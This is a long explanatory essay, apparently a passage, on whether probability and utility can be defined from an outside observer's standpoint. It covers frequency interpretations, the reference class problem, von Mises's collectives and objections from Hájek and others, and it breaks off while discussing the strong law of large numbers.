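# Third-person accounts of probability and utility: frequencies, imagined repetition and selection

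## What is a third-person account of probability and utility?

Probability theory assigns numbers to uncertain events. Decision theory combines these probabilities with utilities, which are numbers for how good or desirable outcomes are, to compare the options of someone who does not know how things will turn out. Writers usually explain both numbers from the chooser's point of view. *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann, 2023) describes the field as an attempt to formalise decision making from the decision maker's perspective, with her own beliefs and values as the inputs. A probability is then a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, measured from 0 to 1. A utility measures how strongly she prefers one outcome to another.

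A third-person account of probability or utility uses only facts available to an outside observer. An observer can count how often it rains. She can also try to work out how often it would rain if the same day were repeated many times, or which ways of choosing keep animals alive and traders solvent, though this is harder. Proponents hope that such facts could replace the credences and preferences normally used to explain probability and utility.

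### Two readings of a rain forecast

The sentence "there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" shows the difference. The National Weather Service's *Anatomy of a Forecast* defines the figure as the likelihood that at least 0.01 inch of precipitation falls at any given point in the forecast area during a set period, normally 12 hours. This specifies what counts as rain, and where and when, but it doesn't explain what the 30% measures, because "likelihood" is only another word for probability.

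On the credence reading, the probability measures the forecaster's confidence. The statistician Bruno de Finetti defined this confidence in terms of bets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains. Someone's credence in rain is 0.3 if 0.3 units of utility is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if it rains and nothing otherwise. Two forecasters with different information can have different credences without either having made a mistake.

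On the frequency reading, the 30% describes the weather. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) gives the standard meteorological meaning, which is that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. This is a relative frequency, the share of cases in a group in which something happens. The group is called the reference class, and here it is the days that follow conditions like today's. The researchers asked 750 people in five cities what the forecast means. Two-thirds of the New Yorkers picked the share of days, but in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecast for leaving out its reference class. One young woman in Athens answered, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." Her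 answer is close to hypothetical frequentism, the philosophical view that a probability is the limit a relative frequency would reach if trials went on forever.

Meteorologists do not all agree on a definition either. Two at the University of Hamburg complained that most published rain probabilities are just the subjective estimate of whoever was consulted. But as Gigerenzer and colleagues point out, forecasters check their accuracy in much the same way whatever definition they hold, by counting days.

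The two readings can give different numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is in the Mind* uses the example of a coin that is said to be biased, without saying which way or by how much. Before seeing the result of a toss, a person with no other information has a credence of 0.5 in heads, because nothing she knows favours either side. The long-run frequency of heads could be almost any value except 0.5, because the coin is biased. Yudkowsky concludes that probability is in the person's mind and not in the coin, whereas a frequentist would conclude that the person does not know the probability.

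Matching frequencies also doesn't make a forecast good. *Safe Probability* (2016) gives the example of a Dutch forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day. It rains on roughly half of Dutch days, so her figure is about right, but it is almost useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her 50% and a rival's 30% for the same day can both be accurate, because hers is the frequency of rain among all days and the rival's is the frequency among days with similar air pressure and temperature.

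### The axioms and expected utility

Both sides do the same arithmetic. In 1933 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov reduced it to a few axioms, which in their elementary form come to three:

- No probability is less than zero.
- The probability that some possibility or other comes about is 1.
- If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

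By the axioms of probability, if each face of a die has probability 1/6, an even number has probability 3/6. The axioms do not determine what the numbers measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that mass, length and area also obey them once scaled so that the total is 1, yet these quantities are not probabilities.

Shares of a finite group automatically obey the probability axioms because they come from counting. Credences can violate the axioms, and the usual argument that they shouldn't uses bets. Suppose a woman's credence is 0.2 that tomorrow's first rain falls before noon, 0.2 that it falls after noon, and only 0.3 that it rains at all. If each bet pays 1, then at her own prices she will buy the two separate bets for a total of 0.4 and sell the single bet on rain for 0.3. If it rains, she collects 1 and pays out 1. If it stays dry, no bet pays, so she loses 0.1 either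 way. Philosophers call such a package of bets a Dutch book, and many have argued from it that a rational person's credences must obey the axioms.

Expected utility combines probabilities with utilities. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = P(o₁) × U(o₁) + P(o₂) × U(o₂) + …

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of option A, and P is the probability of each outcome if the person chooses A. According to the theory, the person should choose the option with the highest total.

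The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Utilities therefore have to represent the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

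*Expected Utility Maximization*, an introductory article on utilitarian ethics, gives a starker case. A donor with a fixed sum can either pay for one patient's treatment, which is certain to save that life, or buy an old medicine for 1,000 people. The medicine has a 1% chance of working against a new strain of their disease, and it will work for all of them or for none. If utility is the number of lives saved, the treatment has an expected utility of 1 and the medicine has 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. So according to the theory, she should buy the medicine, even though she then has a 99% chance of saving nobody. The subtitle of Joe Carlsmith's essay *On expected utility, part 2*, "Why it can be OK to predictably lose", fits such cases.

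An observer will see the medicine save either a thousand people or none, never ten. If the figure of ten is a fact about the world, it must be about something other than this one donation.

### The law of large numbers

An obvious candidate is what would happen over many such donations. The law of large numbers connects these long-run results to probabilities and expected payoffs. It applies to a series of independent trials in which an event has the same probability p each time. For any margin of error, however small, the probability that the event's share of the trials is within that margin of p approaches 1 as the number of trials grows. Similarly, over many repetitions of one gamble, the average payoff is very likely to be close to the expected payoff.

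With a fair coin, the proportion of tails converges quickly to 50% as the number of tosses grows. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the probability that at most 40% of the tosses land tails as 0.377 for 10 tosses, 0.028 for 100, and less than one in a million for 1,000.

The law establishes only that the share of heads will approach one half with a probability that approaches 1. A fair coin could still land heads every time, forever. Someone who wants to define probability as long-run frequency therefore cannot cite the law as proof that frequencies settle at the right values, because the result itself uses the word "probability", which still needs a meaning. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* argues that predictions about long runs also depend on single-case probabilities. Frequentists often hold that a probability implies nothing about one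 trial but does support predictions about a long run of trials. But the thousand tosses happen only once as a group, so anyone who expects about 500 heads from them is relying on the probability of a single, very large event.

The law also requires the trials to be independent, and the version about payoffs requires each prize to be worth the same to a person whatever they have already won. Trials are independent in casino games but not in many other choices. For example, if one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

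### What a representation theorem proves

The utilities in these examples were stipulated. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from preferences between lotteries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains their method with three holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

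This works only if her preferences satisfy four axioms. She must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she must like C at least as much as A (transitivity). If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C must be as good to her as B (continuity). And if she likes B at least as much as A, she must still do so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery (independence). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set of utilities for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

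The axioms rule out some combinations of choices that many people make, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires that 0.34 × U($2,400) be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second requires that it be smaller, so no utilities fit both choices.

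Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the probabilities in their lotteries are given. Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in 1954. His options are acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, and he infers comparative belief from preference. If someone would rather stake a prize on rain than stake the same prize on snow, Savage infers that she thinks rain more likely. From a longer list of axioms, he proved that her preferences fix a single set of probabilities, along with utilities that are unique apart from zero point and unit. His axioms require her to have preferences over a very rich supply of acts, including some that nobody could perform, such as one that ends in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

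These results look well suited to an outside observer, who needs only a record of choices to apply them. If a person's choices meet the axioms, the observer can describe her as maximising expected utility. This makes her only an as-if maximiser, meaning that her choices fit the theory, whatever her actual mental processes. Critics have pointed out that the same choices also fit other descriptions, including some in which her credences break the probability axioms and she does not maximise expected utility. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether the attributed utilities are real.

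Moreover, the probabilities that Savage recovers are still the chooser's own. An observer who applies his method to a gambler learns how likely the gambler thinks rain is, but not how often it rains. The theorems also apply only to choosers whose choices meet the axioms, and they don't explain why anyone's choices would.

### Two projects, and what each would have to deliver

One third-person project tries to tie probabilities to the world through frequencies. Finite frequentism, its simplest form, identifies a probability with a relative frequency among actual cases, while hypothetical frequentism uses imagined cases. The other project explains an agent's choices by the process that produced the agent. If natural selection or bankruptcy removes those who choose in certain ways, the survivors may choose as if they maximised expected utility, and an observer could explain this without supposing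 that any of them calculated anything.

A third-person account of probability and utility might supply at least three different things. The first is a meaning, such as what would make it true that the chance of rain is 30%. The second is guidance, a reason for someone making a decision to take that number into account. The third is an explanation of why people, animals or firms choose as they do.

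A frequency account must first give the meaning of "probability". The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed three tests for any interpretation of probability: the axioms should come out true, there should be some way in principle to find out what the probabilities are, and the interpretation should show why probability is, in Bishop Butler's phrase, "the very guide of life". Counting actual cases does well on the first two tests, but even a perfectly clear definition could fail to show why probability should guide us.

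The selection project has to provide an explanation, including what quantity the survivors maximise and under what conditions, but it does not automatically have to provide guidance. Decision theorists distinguish the claim that people maximise expected utility from the claim that they should, and experiments in which people fail to maximise it do not refute the second claim. Similarly, an account of why some creatures do maximise it would not by itself show that anyone should.

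Guidance is hardest to supply for a choice that someone makes only once. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the purpose of probabilities is to predict how many events in a set will occur. He judges predictions by calibration, which means that the sum of the predictions for a set of events matches the number of those events that occur. Ten forecasts of 30% are calibrated if it rains on exactly three of the ten days. Calibration, Höltgen writes, "tells you how many events will occur, without telling you which ones". That is all a gambler needs if she plays all day for the same stakes, but the donor with one sum to give would like to know which events will occur.

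## Is probability the share of actual cases?

The most direct way to turn probabilities into facts about the world is to count things that happen. Finite frequentism does this with a one-line definition. If B is a finite reference class and A is some attribute, then

P(A in B) = (number of members of B that have A) ÷ (number of members of B)

For the rain forecast, B would be every actual day, past or future, that follows conditions like today's. The share of those days with rain doesn't depend on anyone having an opinion about the weather.

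The logician John Venn, in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, built a theory of probability on counts like these. He wanted the subject to deal with "laws of things and not of the laws of our own minds", and he also thought that belief was hard to measure, because emotions interfere and the evidence is usually complicated.

Venn started by observing that many things are unpredictable one at a time but regular in bulk. No one can tell how long a particular baby will live, but the average length of a large number of lives is fairly stable. When someone claims that two new-born children in three die before the age of 63, Venn takes this to be about a long series of children. It means that the proportion who die by then comes closer to two-thirds as we examine more children, although it may not be exactly 20 in any given group of 30.

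Venn added that only the proportion settles down. The numbers of heads and tails differ by six or more only about 11% of the time in ten tosses of a coin, but nearly 90% of the time in a thousand tosses, even though the share of heads is then usually much closer to one half. Venn's definition also introduces a "limit", so he isn't purely a finite frequentist, but his examples are counts of real births, deaths and shipwrecks.

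The view appeals to an outside observer partly because two people who count the same register of births will get the same number, whatever they expected to find. The statistician Philip Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, contrasts this with the method taught at school, which is to count possible outcomes. A baby is either a boy or a girl, so the school method gives a probability of one half for a boy, whereas a count of actual births in the United Kingdom gives slightly more. Shares of a group also obey the probability axioms automatically, and they can be unknown, so a pollster or an epidemiologist can be wrong about them. Dawid points out that if a probability is instead the odds at which someone would bet, none of her own probabilities are unknown to her.

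Many scientists and economists talk as if probability were simply relative frequency. Almost no philosophers defend this view, partly because of Alan Hájek's *"Mises redux" — Redux* (1996), which gives fifteen arguments against it.

### What a finite group cannot represent

Several of Hájek's arguments are about arithmetic. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down. If it landed heads, the frequency of heads is 1, so according to finite frequentism the probability of heads was 1. On this view, every coin tossed only once is completely biased. A coin tossed 11 times can't be fair either, because it can't land heads on exactly half of its tosses.

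If probability is the share of actual cases, a group of n members allows only multiples of 1/n as probabilities. This rules out irrational probabilities, which physics seems to require. A radioactive nucleus has a 1/2 chance of surviving one half-life, so its chance of surviving half that time is 1/√2 (about 0.707), which is not a ratio of whole numbers.

Defining probability as the share of actual cases also causes trouble for independence. Two attributes are then independent in a group if the share of members with both equals the product of the two separate shares. In a group of 101 patients, this can never happen unless everyone or no one has one of the attributes. If a patients have the first, b have the second and c have both, independence requires 101 × c = a × b. This is impossible when a and b are both between 1 and 100, because 101 is prime and divides neither. So blood type and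 left-handedness would have to be correlated among these patients, simply because there are 101 of them.

Hájek's point about unrepresentative runs is harder to dismiss than the earlier objections, some of which a defender could attribute to small groups. By the usual calculation, a fair coin has only about a 2.5% chance of landing heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 tosses, so we expect fair coins to miss the exact half nearly always, and occasionally by a lot. But if a coin is only ever tossed 1,000 times and lands heads 510 times, the finite frequentist has to say that its probability of heads was 0.51. On this view, it is a contradiction to say that the coin was fair but landed heads slightly too often, even though such a result should be ordinary.

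If probability is the share of actual cases, a coin's fairness can't explain why about half its tosses landed heads, because the fairness just is that share. If a coin has landed heads in five of its ten tosses, one more toss would have changed its probability of heads to 6/11 or 5/11 without changing the coin itself.

Hájek doesn't object to counting as a way to find out what probabilities are. His verdict on finite frequentism is "good methodology, bad analysis".

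### Probabilities as approximate descriptions

In *Instrumental Probability* (2001), the philosopher Clark Glymour accepts that finite frequencies make a poor definition of probability, but he proposes using them to interpret scientists' probability claims. When a scientist says that the heights of adult men have a normal distribution, the claim is literally false because the normal curve is smooth, while the heights of a finite number of men form a histogram with steps. Glymour reads the claim as an approximate description of the histogram. He compares it to the claim that a sample of gas approximately satisfies the ideal gas law, which is useful and informative even though no real gas satisfies the law exactly. Anyone who finds "approximately" too vague can specify how far each bar of the histogram may be from the curve.

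This resolves most of the arithmetical problems. A probability of 1/2 describes 500 heads in 1,001 tosses very well, and 0.707 is close enough to 1/√2. The 101 patients can be close enough to independence for any practical purpose.

Glymour also considers the objection that defining probability as a share of actual cases leads to the gambler's fallacy. Suppose "the probability of heads is 1/2" means that about half of any run of 1,000 or more tosses will be heads. If the first 500 tosses all land heads, the gambler can apparently infer that tails are due, since otherwise the claim will turn out false. Glymour replies that a sensible person who sees 500 heads in a row stops believing that the coin is fair, so she has no reason to expect tails. The inference is correct when she already knows what is in the whole population and draws from it without replacement, because then she can't give up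 the assumption about its proportions. If the first 20 cards from a shuffled pack are all red, 26 of the remaining 32 are black, so the next card is probably black.

Glymour's reply works for gamblers, but I think he concedes Hájek's point about unrepresentative runs. On his reading, a coin that lands heads 500 times in a row and is then melted down was not even approximately fair. He also accepts that approximate frequencies may violate the mathematics of probability, which he regards as a tool anyway.

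Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, develops a similar idea into a definition. He defines probabilities as approximate descriptions, with a stated margin of error, of roughly stable frequencies in finite groups. He uses infinite sequences only as a mathematical device to arrive at these descriptions. The definition covers only the objective probabilities that appear in science, so a jury's confidence in a verdict would need some other account. It also excludes a coin with a single toss, which has no roughly stable frequency.

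### Which group does John Smith belong to?

A second difficulty remains even when the groups are large and the counts are exact. Every person belongs to many groups, and frequencies differ between them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Venn illustrates it with John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (the old name for tuberculosis), whose doctor must decide whether to send him to Madeira. Venn imagines one table of statistics in which Madeira harms most English people who live there, and another in which it helps most consumptives. Both tables could be accurate and both apply to Smith, but they lead to opposite advice.

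Hájek also uses John Smith, and asks how probable it is that he will live to 61, given that he is now 50. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of 50-year-old Englishmen reach 61, but only 40% of 50-year-olds with consumption do. Smith belongs to both groups, so the obvious group to use is 50-year-old Englishmen with consumption. We can't work out their survival rate from the other two figures, because English patients may do better or worse than other patients, so someone has to count them. But Smith may also be a non-smoker, live by the sea and have a brother who recovered. Each further detail can narrow the group, until he is the only member left and the frequency is 0 or 1. A finite frequentist who wants to give Smith a probability between 0 and 1, such as 0.4, has to explain why the narrowing should stop at one group rather than another.

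We can't always choose the narrower group, because some groups overlap without either containing the other. Dawid's example is a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. We could use the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. If the first is 10% and the second is 60%, both seem to be good measures of his risk. A third measure would be his failure rate over many attempts at the same exam. With all these results, we could estimate Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty, but Dawid says it is "far from obvious" how to turn all of that into one number.

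Medical risks have the same problem. In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times about her decision to have both breasts removed as a precaution. She carried a faulty version of the gene BRCA1, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, although, she wrote, "the risk is different in the case of each woman". Dawid traces the figure to the website of Myriad Genetics, a testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either BRCA1 or BRCA2.

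Jolie's number was the top of a range for a group that included carriers of a different gene, but she presented it as a fact about her own body. Her doctors could have counted only BRCA1 carriers, only carriers who had reached her age without cancer, or only carriers with a similar family history. Dawid asks whether she or her doctors were right to treat the group's figure as her individual risk, and he doesn't think the concept of individual risk has a fully satisfactory explanation.

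### The true number and the useful number

There are two problems here. The metaphysical problem is which of these numbers, if any, is John Smith's true probability of reaching 61. The practical problem, which philosophers usually call epistemic, is which number Smith and his doctor should use.

The metaphysical problem arises only for people who think that a single event has one true probability. A finite frequentist can refuse to give Smith a probability and talk only about the probability of reaching 61 among consumptive Englishmen aged 50. Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities, those of one thing given another, are more basic than unconditional ones. Höltgen objects that even specifying the kind of person doesn't determine a single probability, because two mortality tables for the same kind of person can give different rates.

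Someone who takes probabilities to be credences also avoids the metaphysical problem, since her probability for Smith is a fact about her, but she still faces the practical one. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat probabilities as credences about individual patients. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) replies that Fuller has misidentified the difficulty. A doctor with a credence still has to use the same tables and decide which objective considerations to base her credence on.

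A narrower group usually resembles the patient more closely, but it has fewer members, so its frequency is a less reliable guide to new cases. Dawid quotes an example from Hart and colleagues, who were criticising statistical tools that predict whether a particular person will become violent. A card player wins unless the dealer turns over a diamond, so he should win 75% of the time. Over 10,000 deals his share of wins will probably be between 74% and 76%, and over 100 deals between 66% and 82%. Hart and colleagues then apply the same formula to a single deal, get a range of 12% to 99%, and treat it as the margin of error for an individual. Dawid thinks this last step is a mistake, because the player's success rate on a single deal can only be 0% or 100%, and a range of values in between doesn't describe anything.

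The observer's knowledge also matters. If she can't tell the students apart, she can reasonably use the overall failure rate for Karl. Once she learns that he is unusually bright, that rate is still just as accurate, but no longer a good number to use for him.

Höltgen goes further and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". He holds that the purpose of probabilities is to predict totals, and different ways of grouping people give accurate totals for different sets, so there is no need to pick a single group. An insurer with policies on thousands of Englishmen aged 50 can use the rate for all of them, while a sanatorium planning its beds needs the rate for consumptives. On this view, Smith has no true probability for either of them to find. Höltgen therefore says that Jolie was entitled to call the 87% her own risk, so long as she understood that it depended on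 how her doctors had chosen to classify her.

I find this convincing as an answer to the metaphysical problem, at least for medicine and insurance. It solves the practical problem for the insurer, who knows which totals matter to him. I am less sure that it helps Smith, who has no particular interest in how many other consumptives survive.

### Physical chance and exact duplicates

Physics may be different. Physicists talk about the chance that a certain radium nucleus will decay in the next hour without saying which group of nuclei the chance is relative to, and many people take this chance to be a fact about the nucleus. Nick Tosh, in *Finite Frequentism in a Big World*, defends finite frequentism only for chances of this kind. He argues that they have a correct reference class, which consists of everything whose past is exactly like that of the case in question. The past here includes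 every event that could have affected the case through influences travelling no faster than light.

Tosh's reason is that the past is no longer a matter of chance. Suppose Joe had measles as a child. If his reference class included people who never had measles, his present chance of having had it would be below 1, which makes no sense because he did have it. Requiring everyone in the class to have the same past prevents this. The narrowing then stops because no differences in the past remain to divide the group.

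The obvious worry is that Joe will be the only member of the class. Tosh replies that the universe may be far larger than the part we can survey, and may contain many exact duplicates of Joe and everything around him. His view requires such duplicates whenever a chance is strictly between 0 and 1. If Joe has a 43% chance of getting cancer, at least 100 people, including Joe, must share his past in every detail, because 43% of any smaller group isn't a whole number. Their number must also be finite, or the chance will be 0, 1 or undefined. Tosh also accepts that chances can't be irrational numbers, and says we can give up our intuition that they can be.

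In return, he can neatly explain why chances should guide belief. Suppose Joe learns that 43% of the people with exactly his past will get cancer. They all have the same memories and medical records, so he cannot work out from his evidence which of them he is. He should therefore be 43% confident that he will get cancer.

This is a much stronger link to the individual than any mortality table provides, but it leaves out nearly all the probabilities people use. Tosh says that a cancer rate among the obese white male smokers in some survey is not a chance in his sense, and the same goes for Jolie's 87%. No one could check Joe's 43% by counting, as Venn could with a register of deaths, so Tosh has to explain separately how we could learn anything about it from ordinary evidence.

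## Can imagined repetition define probability?

Much of the trouble with finite frequentism comes from the size of the group. The coin that someone melts down after one toss is an extreme case, but we can imagine tossing it forever. Hypothetical frequentism defines probability by what would happen if we did:

P(A in B) = p if and only if the relative frequency of A among the Bs would have the limit p if the series of Bs were infinite

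The limit is p if, for any margin, however small, the frequency eventually comes within that margin of p and stays there. For example, in the alternating sequence HTHTHT..., the share of heads is exactly 1/2 after an even number of tosses and exceeds 1/2 by 1/(2n) after an odd number n. From the 500th toss onwards, the share stays within 0.001 of 1/2, and a similar point exists for any smaller margin.

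This definition allows irrational probabilities, because a series of fractions can have an irrational limit. It also allows a fair coin to land heads 510 times in 1,000 tosses, since ten extra heads don't change the limit of an infinite series. And it still looks like a third-person account, because nobody's opinion affects how the coin would land.

### Von Mises's collectives

The applied mathematician Richard von Mises gave the idea its first exact form in 1919. As Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen explain in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, he thought that probability theory should study random sequences in the way that geometry studies lines and planes. He called such a sequence a collective. For tosses of a coin, a collective has to meet two conditions:

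1. The share of heads among the first N tosses has a limit as N grows.
2. Suppose we pick out infinitely many of the tosses by a rule that never uses the result of the toss in question. The share of heads among these tosses then has the same limit.

The rule may use the results of earlier tosses. We could pick every toss that follows a head, or every toss whose position in the sequence is a prime number, but not every toss that lands heads. *Roots of Randomness*, a chapter on von Mises's definition, calls the two conditions "global regularity" and "local irregularity".

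The sequence HTHTHT... meets the first condition but not the second, because the odd-numbered tosses are all heads. A gambler who noticed this could bet on those tosses alone and win every time. Von Mises observed that nobody has found a betting system that beats games of chance, and he made the failure of all such systems part of his definition.

The second condition is also useful in calculations. Suppose the limit for heads is 0.6, and we divide the tosses into groups of three and record whether heads or tails has the majority in each group. The second condition ensures that later results in a group don't depend on earlier ones, so all three tosses are heads in 0.6³ = 0.216 of the groups, and exactly two are heads in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432 of them. The majorities form a new collective, in which the limit for heads is 0.648. Von Mises thought that probability theory consisted of working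 out how operations like this turn some collectives into others.

He did not say exactly which rules count, but they can't include every rule that exists mathematically. For any sequence of tosses, some list of numbers matches the positions of the heads. The rule "pick the tosses on this list" then selects only heads, without using any results. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) concludes that if we allow all rules, the only collectives left are those in which the limiting frequency of heads is 0 or 1.

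In the 1930s the mathematician Abraham Wald showed that collectives do exist if we allow only a countable set of rules, meaning one we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. He thought this was no real restriction, because any language has only countably many formulas for stating rules.

Wald's construction is simple when there are only a few rules and the limit is to be 1/2. Before each toss, we note which of the rules would pick it. The first time a particular combination of rules comes up, we write down heads, the second time tails, the third time heads, and so on. Each combination then has its own alternating series of heads and tails. Any one rule picks out several of these series in full, so half of the tosses it picks are heads. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed a natural choice of rules, those that a gambler could follow by computation. He pointed out that the mere existence of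 a system is no use to a roulette player unless she can work out which bets to make.

However, each of Wald's alternating series starts with heads, so heads are never in the minority at any point in the sequence. Someone who bet the same sum on heads every time would never be behind. With a real fair coin, the share of heads would, with probability 1, go above and below one half infinitely often. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that for any countable set of rules there is a collective in which heads are never in the minority, so choosing different rules can't remove the defect. He proposed testing sequences with betting strategies that can vary the stake as well as choose the tosses.

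The logician Per Martin-Löf repaired the second condition in 1966, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* describes. He considered the properties that a sequence of fair tosses has with probability 1, such as crossing one half infinitely often. No sequence has all of them, because for any given sequence, being different from that sequence is one of them. So Martin-Löf counted only the properties whose violation a computation could detect, with increasing confidence, from longer and longer stretches of the sequence. He defined a sequence as random if it has all of these. Almost every sequence is random in this sense, and no random sequence has Ville's defect.

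But a frequentist can't use Martin-Löf's definition to define probability, because the definition itself includes the phrase "with probability 1". As Steeger puts it, following Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, we can say only that tossing a coin produces a collective with probability one. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019) nevertheless tries to build probability theory on Martin-Löf's sequences instead of von Mises's. This gives a precise account of what a random series of results looks like, but Martin-Löf's sequences are random relative to an assignment of probabilities, so someone has to supply those probabilities first.

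Ville's result didn't trouble Wald or von Mises much. Wald protested that people who had criticised collectives for excluding some sequences were now criticising them for not excluding enough. But after a 1937 conference in Geneva, most mathematicians preferred to start from Kolmogorov's axioms, which don't require a definition of probability. According to *A New Start*, a chapter on Martin-Löf's work, almost none of the objections to von Mises were cogent.

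### Tosses that never happen

In 2009 Hájek followed his fifteen arguments against finite frequentism with fifteen more against hypothetical frequentism. Several of the new arguments apply whichever rules we choose, and even if we drop the second condition.

One objection to defining probability by imagined repetition is that no fact settles what an infinite run of tosses would have shown. Suppose someone tosses a coin nine times and then destroys it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey compared asking how the tenth toss would have landed to asking for the mass of the tenth planet, at a time when astronomers counted nine. Hájek thinks the coin is the worse case, because a tenth planet would have had some definite mass, whereas if the coin would definitely have landed heads, the toss would not have been a matter of chance.

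A frequentist might reply that she needs a fact only about the limit and not about each toss. Perhaps the coin could have produced many different infinite sequences, but all of them have the same limit. Hájek denies this. A fair coin could land heads forever, or it could produce the sequence

HT HHTT HHHHTTTT HHHHHHHHTTTTTTTT ...

The share of heads here is exactly 1/2 at the end of every run of tails, but it climbs back above 2/3 at the end of every run of heads, so it has no limit. This sequence has probability zero, but so does every other particular infinite sequence of fair tosses, including the ones that look well mixed, so its improbability is no reason to dismiss it.

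Hájek also objects that we have to imagine very strange worlds. To define the probability that a radium atom decays, we must imagine infinitely many radium atoms, but the universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms of all kinds. No one could observe the frequency in such a world, and Hájek calls hypothetical frequencies "unknowable in the strongest sense".

Even an immortal observer would have trouble, because a limit is compatible with any finite record. Suppose a coin lands tails a million times in a row and then alternates between heads and tails forever. The limit for heads is still 1/2, although the share of heads does not reach 0.49 until the 50 millionth toss. The limit would be the same after a billion tails. So "the limit is 1/2" doesn't strictly imply anything about the tosses that anyone will ever see. We can't fix this by adding that a long run will probably be close to its limit,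 because "probably" is the word we are trying to define. For a third-person account, this seems to me the most damaging of the objections, because frequencies were attractive as something an observer could count.

### Reordering the tosses

A frequency in a finite group doesn't depend on the order in which we count its members, but a limit does. Take the sequence HTHTHT... again. Its heads are tosses 1, 3, 5 and so on, and its tails are tosses 2, 4, 6 and so on. Now rearrange them by taking one head and then two tails each time:

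| Place in the new order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the original toss | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Result | H | T | T | H | T | T | H | T | T |

We use up the tails twice as fast as the heads, but there are infinitely many of both, so neither runs out. Every original toss appears exactly once in the new order, with its result unchanged. But after 3n tosses there are n heads, so the limiting frequency of heads is 1/3 instead of 1/2. By mixing heads and tails in other proportions, we could get any limit from 0 to 1.

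For one coin, we can use the order in which the tosses happen, but many groups have no natural order. If we imagine infinitely many patients with the same disease, we could list them by date of birth or by distance from Paris, and the share who recover could have a different limit in each list. Steeger mentions that the same difficulty arises in population genetics, where textbooks sometimes treat a population as infinite. "Three-quarters of the population carry this gene" makes good sense only if the population is finite.

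Repetition also requires us to decide what stays the same from one trial to the next. Hájek imagines a darts player who throws repeatedly at the bull's-eye. She improves with practice, and a few hits in a row may give her confidence or make her nervous, so the limiting frequency of hits over all her throws isn't the probability that she hits with her next one. We could imagine infinitely many throws with her skill fixed at its present level, but Hájek replies that her present skill would then determine the probability and the frequency would be an "idle wheel".

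### The law of large numbers

Some of the objections are technical and can be answered technically. One such objection concerns countable additivity: we normally want the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them happens. Limits of frequencies can violate this. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., each number occurs only once, so its frequency approaches 0, and these limits add up to 0, but the frequency of getting some number is always 1.

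Pruss (2012), in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, avoids this by changing the definition. For a sequence of real numbers, such as the positions where darts land along a line, he looks for an ordinary probability distribution that gives every interval a probability equal to its limiting frequency. There is at most one such distribution, and if it exists, he defines it as the probability. If it doesn't, as with 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., the sequence defines no probabilities. Pruss thinks the proposal's main philosophical weakness is that it gives intervals a special role.

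Pruss suggests that frequentists can accept cases such as a fair coin landing heads forever, because they occur only with probability zero. The strong law of large numbers, which applies to infinite series of trials, seems to support him. According to this law, an event's relative frequency converges with probability 1 to the event's probability p.

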